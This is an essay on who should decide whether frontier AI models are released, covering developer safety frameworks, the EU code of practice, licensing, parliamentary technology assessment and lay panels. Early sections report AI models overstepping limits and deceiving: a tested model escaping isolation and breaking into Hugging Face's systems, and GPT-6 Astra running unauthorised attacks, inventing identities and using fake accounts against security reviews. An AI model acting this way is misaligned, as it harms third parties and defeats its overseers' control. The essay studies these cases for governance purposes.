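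OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a breach that happened during the company's own cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see what the models could do. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a general weakness of capability thresholds, because developers need to choose safeguards for testing before they know from the tests how capable the model is. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The monitoring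 adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and released the model as GPT-6 Astra by the end of the month.

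The threshold did make OpenAI stop for a while, which is evidence that such policies have some effect. But OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified good enough safeguards, and it wrote the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. No formal step required anyone to decide whether the public should have a model with these abilities. OpenAI argues that the same abilities benefit defenders by helping them find and fix flaws before attackers use them. That may be right, but its framework does not require anyone to test the argument before release.

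It is also unclear how stable OpenAI's process is. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI has since proposed an earlier checkpoint. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would help with the problem of late tests, since a developer would have to make its case before spending most of the money. The proposal covers whether training is safe, but not whether the model is worth training.

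### The European code of practice

The developers' own policies are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to the public. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined.

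Risk acceptance is the judgment that the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough to proceed. Commitment 4 of the code's Safety and Security chapter makes this a separate step with three parts.

The developer first has to set criteria for each systemic risk, normally by defining tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. The developer also has to explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

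The developer then applies the criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the tests, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer decides that a model would pose an unacceptable risk if it could complete half the steps in making a certain weapon. The model completes 42% in tests, but past tests have underestimated such abilities by up to 10 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, the developer would have to treat the result as 52%, which is over the limit.

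Finally, the developer may proceed with developing, using or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the developer must take whatever steps are necessary, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. It then improves the safeguards and repeats the assessment.

This is a real duty not to proceed, which the companies' own policies state less consistently. But the developer still chooses the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. Commitment 4 does not require the developer to show that the model is needed. The procedure after a failed assessment is also designed to make the model acceptable, so failing usually only delays it.

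OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the code. OpenAI wrote it for the European rules and a Californian law. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, and that it will document why it finds a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it.

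OpenAI describes tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. It gives none for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although this is one of the four risks for which the code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that developers can often deal with this risk better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on how many people use a model and for what. But the approach sets no clear limit on manipulation risk for deciding whether to release a model.

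The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's article that month, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A public body can therefore overrule a developer in Europe. Developers report to the Commission's AI Office but do not need its approval to release a model, so the Commission would often be acting against a model that people already use. If the developer has published the weights, a ban would not get the copies back.

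### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The problem was the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the model as more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task. The two faults are worse together, because a model that exceeds its instructions may then give a false account of what it did.

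OpenAI appears to have made the decision alone. Under its framework, the chief executive has the final say. Its explanation gave outsiders little to check. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of researchers' comments, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders could tell neither whether the model had narrowly failed nor whether OpenAI had set the pass mark before seeing the results.

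Withholding the model also left its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in use. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson says it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real. A successor slightly worse than Astra might have added only a little risk. It might have met a standard that only required each model to be about as safe as the last, so OpenAI's decision was stricter than such a standard.

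OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, in late October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to *AI #195* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

Of the four verdicts, "not yet" fits the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because better results on the same tests would have changed it. OpenAI immediately set out to get those results. A "no" would have meant refusing to offer the public any model that can break into well-protected systems unaided, however obedient the model was. OpenAI had already chosen to offer such a model when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it did not revisit that choice when testing the successor.

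Baronchelli compared the case to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, but it also shows that the decision dealt only with a fault in one product. Whether society should be organized around such models is a separate question, just as whether a city should build its streets around cars doesn't depend on one car's faulty brakes.

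"Not yet" may still have been the right verdict. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of legitimate tasks, and developers can try to correct a tendency to deceive, so one round of bad results would be a poor reason to refuse the model permanently. However, Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem's cause, and said developers need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

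### Whether a company should make this decision

Jasper Jackson, a journalist at the AI publication Transformer, thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Some of his reasons are specific to the company. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models, and he says it apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

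Jackson's more general reason is that any developer has a financial interest in releasing the best model on the market. After OpenAI announced the delay, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company that resists this pressure once may give in the next time, or its competitors may not resist it at all. He therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

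OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the most cynical version of this view, since the company withheld a product just before its annual developer conference. But it is one decision, and the public is much more likely to hear about a model that a company withholds than about one it should have withheld but released. The argument also applies to honest companies, because even they are a poor choice to decide how much risk other people should take for their products. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital bears the harm without having had any say in the release.

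Developers know their models best, which is a good reason to involve them in testing but a weaker reason to let them decide on release. They have the weights, the training records and months of experience, and a government official who sees the model for two weeks may miss a fault that the developer's staff would recognise. Drug companies also know their products best, but regulators require their data and make the decision on approval. Developers can also be wrong about their own models, as OpenAI was about the one that broke into Hugging Face. And knowing what a model does is different from having the right to decide that its risks are acceptable.

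A more serious objection is that governments lack the staff, computing power and expertise to do the job. OpenAI seems to agree that they need more, since it asks for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. The UK institute's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that a government body can find serious problems, but it published those findings after the model was released.

The pace of releases adds to the difficulty. In the five weeks to 5 November, OpenAI published safety material on updates to two GPT-6 models, on GPT-6.1 Terra, and on GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. A regulator that needed three months for each release would have fallen far behind. It could save time by reviewing only models that cross a threshold or differ substantially from one it has already approved, but to identify those models, it would have to trust the developer's tests or run its own.

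Licensing could also entrench the largest companies. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half that of a company that earns $10 million. Large companies can also afford to help write the standards, and Barez worries that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit. A capability threshold would reduce the problem, because very few small companies build models that reach it. But a newcomer with a very capable model would still face the full cost just as it began to compete.

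Governments also have their own interests. A minister who can block models might block one to punish a company for criticising the government, or might approve a dangerous model because the army wanted it. These risks are a reason to have published criteria, an independent regulator and a right of appeal, but they do not show that the company should decide instead.

Developers partly accept Jackson's conclusion. Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. It adds that this oversight should not create unnecessary work for smaller developers. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told Science Media Centre that governments, not AI companies, should lead in setting clear rules with enforceable limits.

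### Who has to prove what

If governments get the power to block a model, the effect of that power will depend on who has the burden of proof. Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until it shows that the model is safe enough. The alternative is to let developers release models unless the government shows that one is too dangerous.

Anthropic chose the second approach in a bill it circulated privately in the US Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would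 rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

A demanding standard protects developers from arbitrary bans, and a court is harder to pressure than an agency under a minister's control. But a government could rarely meet the standard before release. If OpenAI had decided to launch GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, the government would have had evidence that the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions more than earlier ones did. It would probably still have lost, because it would have had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and even a researcher who supported withholding the model could not tell how likely it was to do harm.

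The burden of proof also limits which questions a court can consider. A government that has to prove imminent catastrophe can't argue that a model offers too little benefit for its risks, that a safer alternative exists, or that the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. Those arguments could matter in a licensing system only if the law made them grounds for refusing a licence. The companies' policies and the European code concentrate on whether a model is safe enough. A regulator that used the same criteria would take the decision away from the company but would still consider the same question.

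## Parliamentary technology assessment

A legislature can ask wider questions about a technology than a safety regulator usually does, including whether the public needs it and what else would serve the same purpose. Since the 1970s, several legislatures have had offices that practise technology assessment, the study of a technology's wider consequences. These offices advise elected members, who make the decisions.

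### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s the US government was increasing its research spending, and members of Congress doubted that they could judge the programmes they were funding. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) more because it wanted technical advice independent of the president than because it worried about technology itself.

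The dispute over the supersonic transport, a proposed faster-than-sound airliner, showed that Congress could hear independent criticism from the president's science advisers only as long as the president tolerated it. President Nixon's administration supported the aircraft and a missile defense system, but some of his science advisers opposed both projects before Congress. Kunkle reports that Nixon saw this as insubordination and abolished the advisory committee in January 1973.

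Emilio Daddario, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on science, introduced a bill for an assessment office in 1970. He said of technology that people had to learn "how and when to apply it; how and when not to apply it". This was close to asking whether to deploy a technology at all. It alarmed industry, and critics called the idea "technology arrestment".

The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that human societies were too complex for any committee to trace the effects of technology, even past technology. He wanted to charge polluters a fee and leave the rest to the market. A fee works well for harm that is already measurable, such as chimney smoke, but less well for a technology that nobody has used yet, because the government has to estimate the harm before it can set the fee.

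Daddario and his allies answered the critics by promising a more limited role for the office. When the House debated the bill in February 1972, supporters said that the office would provide information but would not make policy or even recommendations. Members of Congress who wanted to know when not to apply a technology would therefore have to raise the question themselves. The House passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, and Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in October.

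### How OTA worked

Under the original bill, the president would have appointed four of the 11 members of OTA's board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the president would in effect control the office, and persuaded the House to put members of Congress in charge. The final board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the two parties, plus the director, who had no vote.

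OTA began work in 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by another of Congress's support agencies, describes its duties and methods. A full study went roughly like this:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for the study. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board.
2. OTA's staff defined the question with the help of outside contractors and an advisory panel.
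3. They collected data and expert opinion. Federal agencies had to supply information on request.
4. They estimated the technology's effects and compared them with those of other technologies and programmes that could reach the same goal.
5. Outside experts reviewed the work.
6. OTA gave the report to the committee and usually published it. The report set out options for Congress without recommending one.

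The fourth step went further than much of today's AI assessment, including Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act. An OTA study of the welfare program would have had to consider phoning people instead of stopping their payments.

OTA had political reasons for not making recommendations. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that members of Congress often want a trustworthy account of their options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, rather than to be told what to do. OTA's board, split equally between the two parties, would also have struggled to defend the office if it kept taking sides.

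The board controlled OTA's subjects closely. It was expected to consult a council of outside experts, created by Congress, about what to study. But it approved the first study, on generic drugs, without consulting the council, because it did not want to wait a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975. OTA's second director drew up his own list of priorities, which annoyed the board, and he left after about a year. From then on, OTA mostly studied what committees asked it to study.

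### Why Congress closed it

By 1995 OTA had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its annual budget was about $21 million. Republicans, who had just won control of Congress and wanted a smaller government, stopped its funding that year.

Those who wanted to close OTA argued mainly that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said that other agencies could do the same work. Kunkle, writing before the closure, thought OTA's caution had made it more vulnerable to this charge. It had stayed out of trouble by answering committees' requests for information, which made it look more like Congress's other research services.

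Critics also called OTA slow and biased. Some reports took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said too many arrived well after Congress had decided. The charge of bias stemmed largely from OTA's 1984 paper on President Reagan's planned defence against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said OTA staff had set out to discredit the plan. Three outside reviewers defended the paper, although Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Congressman Rush Holt later said OTA had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

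The missile dispute shows that leaving out recommendations only partly protects an assessor from attack. If a report concludes that a weapon will not work, readers can see what that implies about building it, so the weapon's supporters will attack the report.

There is little firm evidence about how much OTA influenced Congress. The Congressional Research Service says that its work helped shape debate and legislation on energy, health care and other subjects. But in 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on complaints from colleagues that most of the studies were gathering dust in a warehouse. These accounts could both be true, since OTA produced 750 documents and some may have had much more influence than others. Counting the laws that followed a report would not show whether the report influenced them, because committees tended to request reports on subjects they were already considering.

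Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive OTA just by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget included nothing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has taken on some of OTA's work and produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019.

### Testing the lie detector

OTA's study of the polygraph, or lie detector, shows in more detail how an assessment can affect a decision. In February 1983 Brooks, who by then chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and his colleague Frank Horton asked OTA to review the scientific evidence. In March, Reagan authorised agencies to make employees take polygraph tests during leak investigations and to penalise those who refused. In October the administration announced that agencies could also use the tests to screen staff and applicants with access to highly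 classified information.

The Office of Technology Assessment published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983. A polygraph records changes in a person's breathing, circulation and sweating, but it can't detect a lie. An examiner compares the person's reactions to different kinds of questions and infers whether the person is being deceptive.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found 24 usable studies of polygraph tests in investigations of particular crimes. In the ten that covered real cases, examiners on average correctly identified 86% of guilty people and 76% of innocent ones, and wrongly judged 19% of innocent people to be deceptive. Most of the remaining results were missed lies or inconclusive tests. The share of innocent people correctly cleared ranged from 12.5% to 94.1% across the studies. OTA concluded that the tests did better than chance in such investigations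 but could still produce many errors.

It found almost no research on screening, and refused to assume that the results from criminal cases would carry over. It also explained why even a very accurate test could do badly. If *g* is the share of people who are guilty, *d* is the share of guilty people the test catches, and *f* is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged people who are guilty = *gd* / (*gd* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

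In a criminal investigation, the police may have narrowed the list to a few suspects, so *g* is fairly high. In screening it is usually tiny. OTA's hypothetical examples, each for 1,000 people, show the effect:

| Guilty people | Accuracy of the test | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | About 47 | About 47 | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 95 | About a third |
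| 1 | 95% | 1 | 50 | About 2% |
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 10 | About 9% |

The National Security Agency (NSA) replied that it had very few false positives and never relied on the test alone. It also said that the information people gave before and after the test mattered most, which suggests that it used the polygraph mainly to get admissions. This is a serious reply, because a machine that can't detect lies could still produce confessions if people believed it worked. But it defends the polygraph as an interrogation technique, and someone would then have to decide whether the government should frighten its employees into confessing.

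The Office of Technology Assessment did not try to answer that question. It limited the study to validity, as Congress had asked, and says that it did not consider ethics, privacy, constitutional rights or usefulness in detail. The report therefore covered measurement and part of sufficiency, and left justification to Congress.

### Did the study cause the 1988 law?

Five years later the U.S. Congress passed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which bars most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test. Cross (1989) says in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that the law eliminated 85% of the tests then being given. Few technology assessments have been followed by such a large change.

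Some details of the law fit OTA's findings. An employer may still request a polygraph test when investigating a particular loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion. OTA had found the best evidence under these conditions. The employer also needs other evidence before dismissing anyone. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) names Edward Kennedy, who had been the first chairman of OTA's board, as the senator who introduced the Senate bill.

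But the study can't have been the whole cause, and may not have been the main one. House committees had already concluded in 1965 and 1976 that there was too little evidence for the polygraph. Congress also had reasons unrelated to accuracy. The Congressional Research Service (1985) described complaints that the tests invaded privacy and that a possibly mistaken result could stay in an employee's file and keep them from getting later jobs. The index to the Congressional Record's *Polygraph Protection Act* lists a 1985 bill under the heading "Prevention of Denial of Employment Opportunities", and the 1988 Act states nearly the same purpose. The Act also forbids examiners working under some of its exemptions to ask about religion, politics or sexual behaviour, and such questions would be objectionable even if the polygraph never made a mistake.

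The exemptions are the strongest evidence against the simple account that OTA's report led to the Act. OTA had studied the federal government's plans, and the Act does not apply to the federal government. The Act also lets private security firms and drug companies test certain applicants, although nothing in OTA's report suggests that the polygraph works better on people applying to be security guards than on people applying to be shop assistants. Political influence probably explains part of this. *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), a CIA memo, told the agency's security director that congressional staff could deal with any concerns the CIA's exemptions did not already cover.

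OTA's finding therefore probably strengthened the case others were already making on grounds of workers' rights, and it gave Congress a principled way to separate investigations from screening. The finding had much less effect where security agencies wanted to keep screening. The Energy Department kept using polygraphs to screen people without specific cause until 2006 (Congressional Research Service, 2007), and by then the National Academy of Sciences had published another critical review.

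### European offices

European parliaments adopted the idea and kept it after Congress closed OTA. Their offices formed a network, European Parliamentary Technology Assessment, in 1990. It has 14 full members and 10 associates, including the US Government Accountability Office. A full member must serve a parliament and have its own budget, secretariat and programme of work.

The members are organized quite differently. In France and Finland, parliamentarians do the assessments themselves. In Germany, a research institute runs the Bundestag's office under contract. The Dutch Rathenau Institute works on the social side of science and technology but has no direct link to parliament.

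Armin Grunwald, a physicist and philosopher, has headed the Bundestag's technology assessment office since 2002. He describes its rules in an interview, *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026). Parliament chooses the subjects, and the researchers then work under a contract that protects their independence. Like OTA, the office offers options without saying which is best. Grunwald compares assessors to mapmakers, who show where different roads lead and let others choose the route.

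Under the German design, members of parliament request the reports, so somebody in parliament is more likely to want them. But members can also avoid a subject. If the governing parties have already promised to put AI into public services, they may not request a study of whether to do so. An institute outside parliament is better placed to raise an unwelcome question and can address the public directly, but it can be less sure that any committee wants the answer. A country that can afford both arrangements has good reason to use both, or at least to let its parliamentary office choose a few subjects each year.

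Dutch researchers also developed constructive technology assessment, in which assessors try to influence designers while a technology is still taking shape. This helps with the problem of late tests, but people designing something together are likely to discuss how to do it well. *Making the invisible visible* (Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden, 2019) notes that companies and regulation dominated the discussion in some constructive assessment workshops. Exercises with lay people, such as consensus conferences, were more likely to ask whether a technology was desirable, but the answers rarely turned into plans for action.

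### The missing ethics

In 1999 Grunwald argued that technology assessment had a "normative deficit". Assessors knew a lot about technologies and their effects, but they avoided examining and justifying the values they needed to judge those effects. He thought philosophers who wrote about the ethics of technology had an "operational deficit", because they knew too little about how people develop technologies and make policy.

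In its polygraph study, for example, OTA could calculate that a 99% accurate test would flag ten innocent employees for each guilty one. But to decide whether catching the guilty employee was worth putting the other ten under suspicion, Congress also needed a moral argument, and OTA had left moral arguments out.

Lucivero and colleagues add that assessments, like evaluations, contain values, but that assessors often leave them hidden. Assessors also tend to study whether people accept a technology rather than the harder question of whether it is acceptable. Suppose a survey found that 80% of welfare claimants did not mind the program that stops payments. The other 20% might still have a good objection, especially if they were the ones who had lost money.

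One objection is that an assessor who makes moral judgments will lose the trust of half the parliament, as OTA did over missile defence. Grunwald's current position partly answers this. He says that assessors now widely accept that they have to deal with values openly, and that ethics can offer them conditional conclusions. For example, an assessor could write that if nobody should lose essential income before a person has checked the facts, the welfare office must not stop payments automatically. Members who reject the condition can reject the conclusion. This seems a reasonable compromise because it gives parliament a reasoned case against deployment and leaves the decision to people whom voters can remove.

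### The Collingridge dilemma

Any assessor also has to choose when to do the study. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge, states the difficulty:

- Early on, people can still change a technology fairly easily, but they can't easily predict its effects until it is extensively developed and widely used.
- Once it is widely used, they can see its effects, but it has become difficult to control or change.

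The dilemma describes a tendency, and a technology can sometimes be controlled late. Federal agencies gave about 23,000 polygraph tests in 1982, more than three times as many as in 1973, so OTA was studying a technology already in wide use. Congress still ended most private testing, but it had much less success with the agencies that had come to depend on the polygraph.

Open-weight AI models are a harder case than the polygraph because nobody can recall them once they are released. The period in which a government can act easily may end on the day of release, before most of the effects are visible.

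Grunwald doubts that designers can determine a technology's consequences in advance, even with good intentions, because people find uses that nobody planned. He recommends following a technology through its development and then monitoring its actual effects. For AI, this favours releasing a model in stages, with a new assessment at each stage. It also means an early study should focus on which choices would be hard to undo, since assessors can often judge that with more confidence than they can predict how people will use a model.

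### Would the model work for AI?

Parliamentary assessment could fill several gaps in how governments and companies now judge AI. The assessor does not sell the system, can compare it with other ways of meeting the same need, including ways without AI, and reports to people who have a mandate to weigh one group's benefit against another's harm. Grunwald adds that showing people real alternatives can weaken the claim that there is no alternative. AI developers make a version of this claim when they say a rival will release a similar model anyway.

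#### The time a study takes

OTA's full studies could take 18 months or more. An office that began one when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would finish in about March 2028, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. A full study of a particular model would nearly always describe a product that its developer had replaced.

Assessors can work faster. OTA also gave Congress briefings, testimony and short memoranda. It finished the polygraph study in about nine months, but it did so by reviewing existing research on one question and leaving out ethics, privacy and usefulness. An office that hurried an AI study in the same way might produce another report on how well the system performs, and developers and testing institutes already supply those.

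Parliaments would do better to study subjects that change more slowly than models do. Whether a city should profile people who apply for welfare depends little on which model it uses. Amsterdam spent years on Smart Check without settling that question, so an 18-month study at the start would not have been slow. Parliaments could also study in advance what benefits would justify publishing the weights of a model that can help with cyberattacks. The conclusions would be ready when such a model arrived, though somebody else would have to test the model.

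Parliamentary assessments therefore take too long to check each release, but this matters much less if they are used to set the criteria by which others judge releases.

#### Advice that nobody has to take

No office described here can stop a technology. A government can deploy a system even after reading an excellent report on the case against it. Grunwald replies that a study can have effects without binding anyone. A well-known study by the Bundestag's office on the effects of a long power cut had an impact even before the office published the results. He admits that this view assumes arguments matter in politics, and that lobbying and power matter too.

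The limit also makes sense, because the staff of an assessment office have no more mandate than evaluators to decide what risks other people should bear. If their reports were binding, governments and companies would fight over appointments, and the office's studies would become less trustworthy.

The polygraph study mattered partly because Congress was considering the administration's policy and could pass a law. When a company is about to release a frontier model, there is usually no vote for a report to inform. Members who agree with the report may have nothing to decide until the model is in use.

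Access to evidence would be another problem. OTA could demand information from federal agencies, but it could not run laboratories or test facilities. The CIA told OTA that classified research supported the agency's use of the polygraph, and OTA did not review that research. An office assessing a frontier model would similarly depend on tests that the developer had run and might not want to share.

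The objection that parliamentary technology assessment is only advisory is weaker when the legislature has a law or budget to vote on, such as funding for AI in welfare offices. It is strong when a company can act without anyone's permission. Parliament would then first have to pass a law giving someone the power to refuse, and an assessment could help it decide the grounds for refusal.

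## Consensus conferences and other lay panels

The staff of a parliamentary assessment office usually leave value judgments to politicians, who may not know what voters would think of a new technology if they had time to study it. One way to find out is a consensus conference, in which a lay panel (a small group of non-specialists) questions experts in public and writes a joint report on the technology.

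The US National Institutes of Health introduced the consensus conference in 1977 as a meeting of specialists to settle a dispute over breast cancer screening. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) describes how the Danish Board of Technology replaced the specialists with lay people. Denmark's parliament had created the Board to assess technologies and support public debate. The Board held 24 of these conferences from 1987 to 2005, on subjects from gene therapy to the future of the private car. Denmark abolished the Board in 2011, and a non-profit foundation continued its work.

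### The Danish procedure

The Co-Intelligence Institute, which promotes public deliberation, describes most of the procedure, and a 2010 report from the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, adds details about how it ends. A conference went roughly like this:

1. The Board chose a subject and helped select a steering committee of experts and interested groups, who checked that the process was balanced.
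2. It advertised for volunteers and picked about 14 of them, with a mix of ages, sexes, education, jobs and home regions.
3. The panel met for two weekends to study the subject. The members wrote the questions for the conference and helped choose the experts.
4. On the first day of the conference, 12 to 15 experts answered those questions in public.
5. On the second day, the panel cross-examined the experts together, so that it could play one off against another.
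6. The panel wrote its report. It looked for conclusions that all its members could accept, and often recorded points on which they could not agree.
7. Just before the closing press conference, the experts could correct factual mistakes in the report.
8. The panel presented the report to politicians, journalists and the public.

Letting the panel write the questions matters a great deal for deployment decisions. A committee of engineers assessing the welfare program described earlier might ask how accurate it is, while a lay panel could ask why the office wants to stop anyone's payments. It also matters that experts can correct only factual errors. An expert could tell the panel that the program would wrongly flag 950 households, not 95, but could not make the panel delete a sentence saying that 950 is too many.

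The panel has 14 to 16 people according to Fixdal (1997), or 12 to 16 according to Perko (2025). The public part lasts three or four days, and the Wilson Center report estimates that exercises of this kind take 2 to 12 months in all. That is faster than most of OTA's full studies, partly because the panel relies on what experts already know. Britain's first conference, on plant biotechnology, cost £86,000, or about $150,000 at the time. The first US panel cost about $64,000, but its members all lived near Boston, so the organisers did not have to pay for cross-country travel.

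### Cases about whether to proceed

The first Danish conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament then decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. The decision ruled out one use of public money but did not in itself stop companies from paying for such research. After a conference in 1989 on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and insects in food, Denmark allowed the treatment only for dried spices. Another conference that year, on mapping the human genome, also led to legislation, according to research that Guston cites.

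These decisions fit the idea that lay panels can influence whether a country uses a technology. But the order of events doesn't prove it, because Parliament might have decided the same way without the panels. Similarly, the US polygraph law followed OTA's report but might have passed without it.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had given residents a more direct role in such a decision ten years earlier. In 1976 Harvard University was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and some scientists and residents feared that dangerous organisms could escape. The city council called for a pause in the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents who were not specialists in the field. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the federal safety guidelines and some extra conditions, and the council wrote the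 conditions into local law.

The link between the lay panel and the decision was much clearer in Cambridge than in Denmark. The council had asked the board for advice on a decision it was about to make, it had the power to act on that advice, and the pause kept the question open while the board worked.

A Canadian public inquiry in the 1970s heard from many more lay people, after energy companies proposed a gas pipeline through the northern wilderness. The judge who led it, Thomas Berger, took evidence from experts in formal hearings and travelled to 35 remote communities, where nearly 1,000 Inuit and other Indigenous people testified. The Wilson Center report describes how Inuit hunters added to the experts' understanding of sea ice and oil spills. Experts tended to treat the pipeline as a single project, while residents expected more industry to follow. The inquiry influenced the government's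 decision to reject the proposed route in favour of one along an existing highway. Because the residents were witnesses rather than panel members, Berger decided how much weight to give their testimony.

Lay panels can also consider alternatives, even on a small scale. In 1998 students at McMaster University in Canada organised a shortened consensus conference on whether the university should require every student to have a laptop. Guston reports that the panel criticised the plan and suggested better ways to achieve its goals.

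### What influence the panels had

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, examined whether 13 past conferences had affected politicians and the public. Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to measure public awareness of the conferences. According to Guston's summary, the study found that the conferences had influenced debate in parliament and within the parties. Joss concluded that participation should help political decision-making, not replace it.

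Asking politicians is a sensible way to learn whether they used a report, but a weaker way to learn whether it changed their minds. A politician who already opposed food irradiation might remember the panel as influential because it supplied a good quotation. To distinguish use from persuasion, a researcher would need to record politicians' views before the panel met.

Guston studied the first US panel, which met near Boston in April 1997 to discuss telecommunications and the future of democracy. Guston's students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the 15 panellists and most of the experts and steering committee, seven to nine months later. They asked about four kinds of influence:

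| Influence on | What the interviews showed |
|---|---|
| Public decisions | None that anyone could name |
| Policymakers' thinking | Almost nothing on telecommunications, but some interest in using citizens' panels |
| Experts and organisers | 3 of 20 learned something about telecommunications, and 11 of 20 about citizen participation |
| Panellists | 9 of 14 learned something about telecommunications, and 4 of 14 felt more able to influence policy |

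The panel had little chance of changing policy. Its organisers mainly wanted to test whether the method would work in the United States. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and the panellists chose not to address the decisions that officials still had to make. The subject was also so broad that policymakers could do little with the report. Only two people connected with the federal government took part, and a snowstorm kept a New York Times reporter away.

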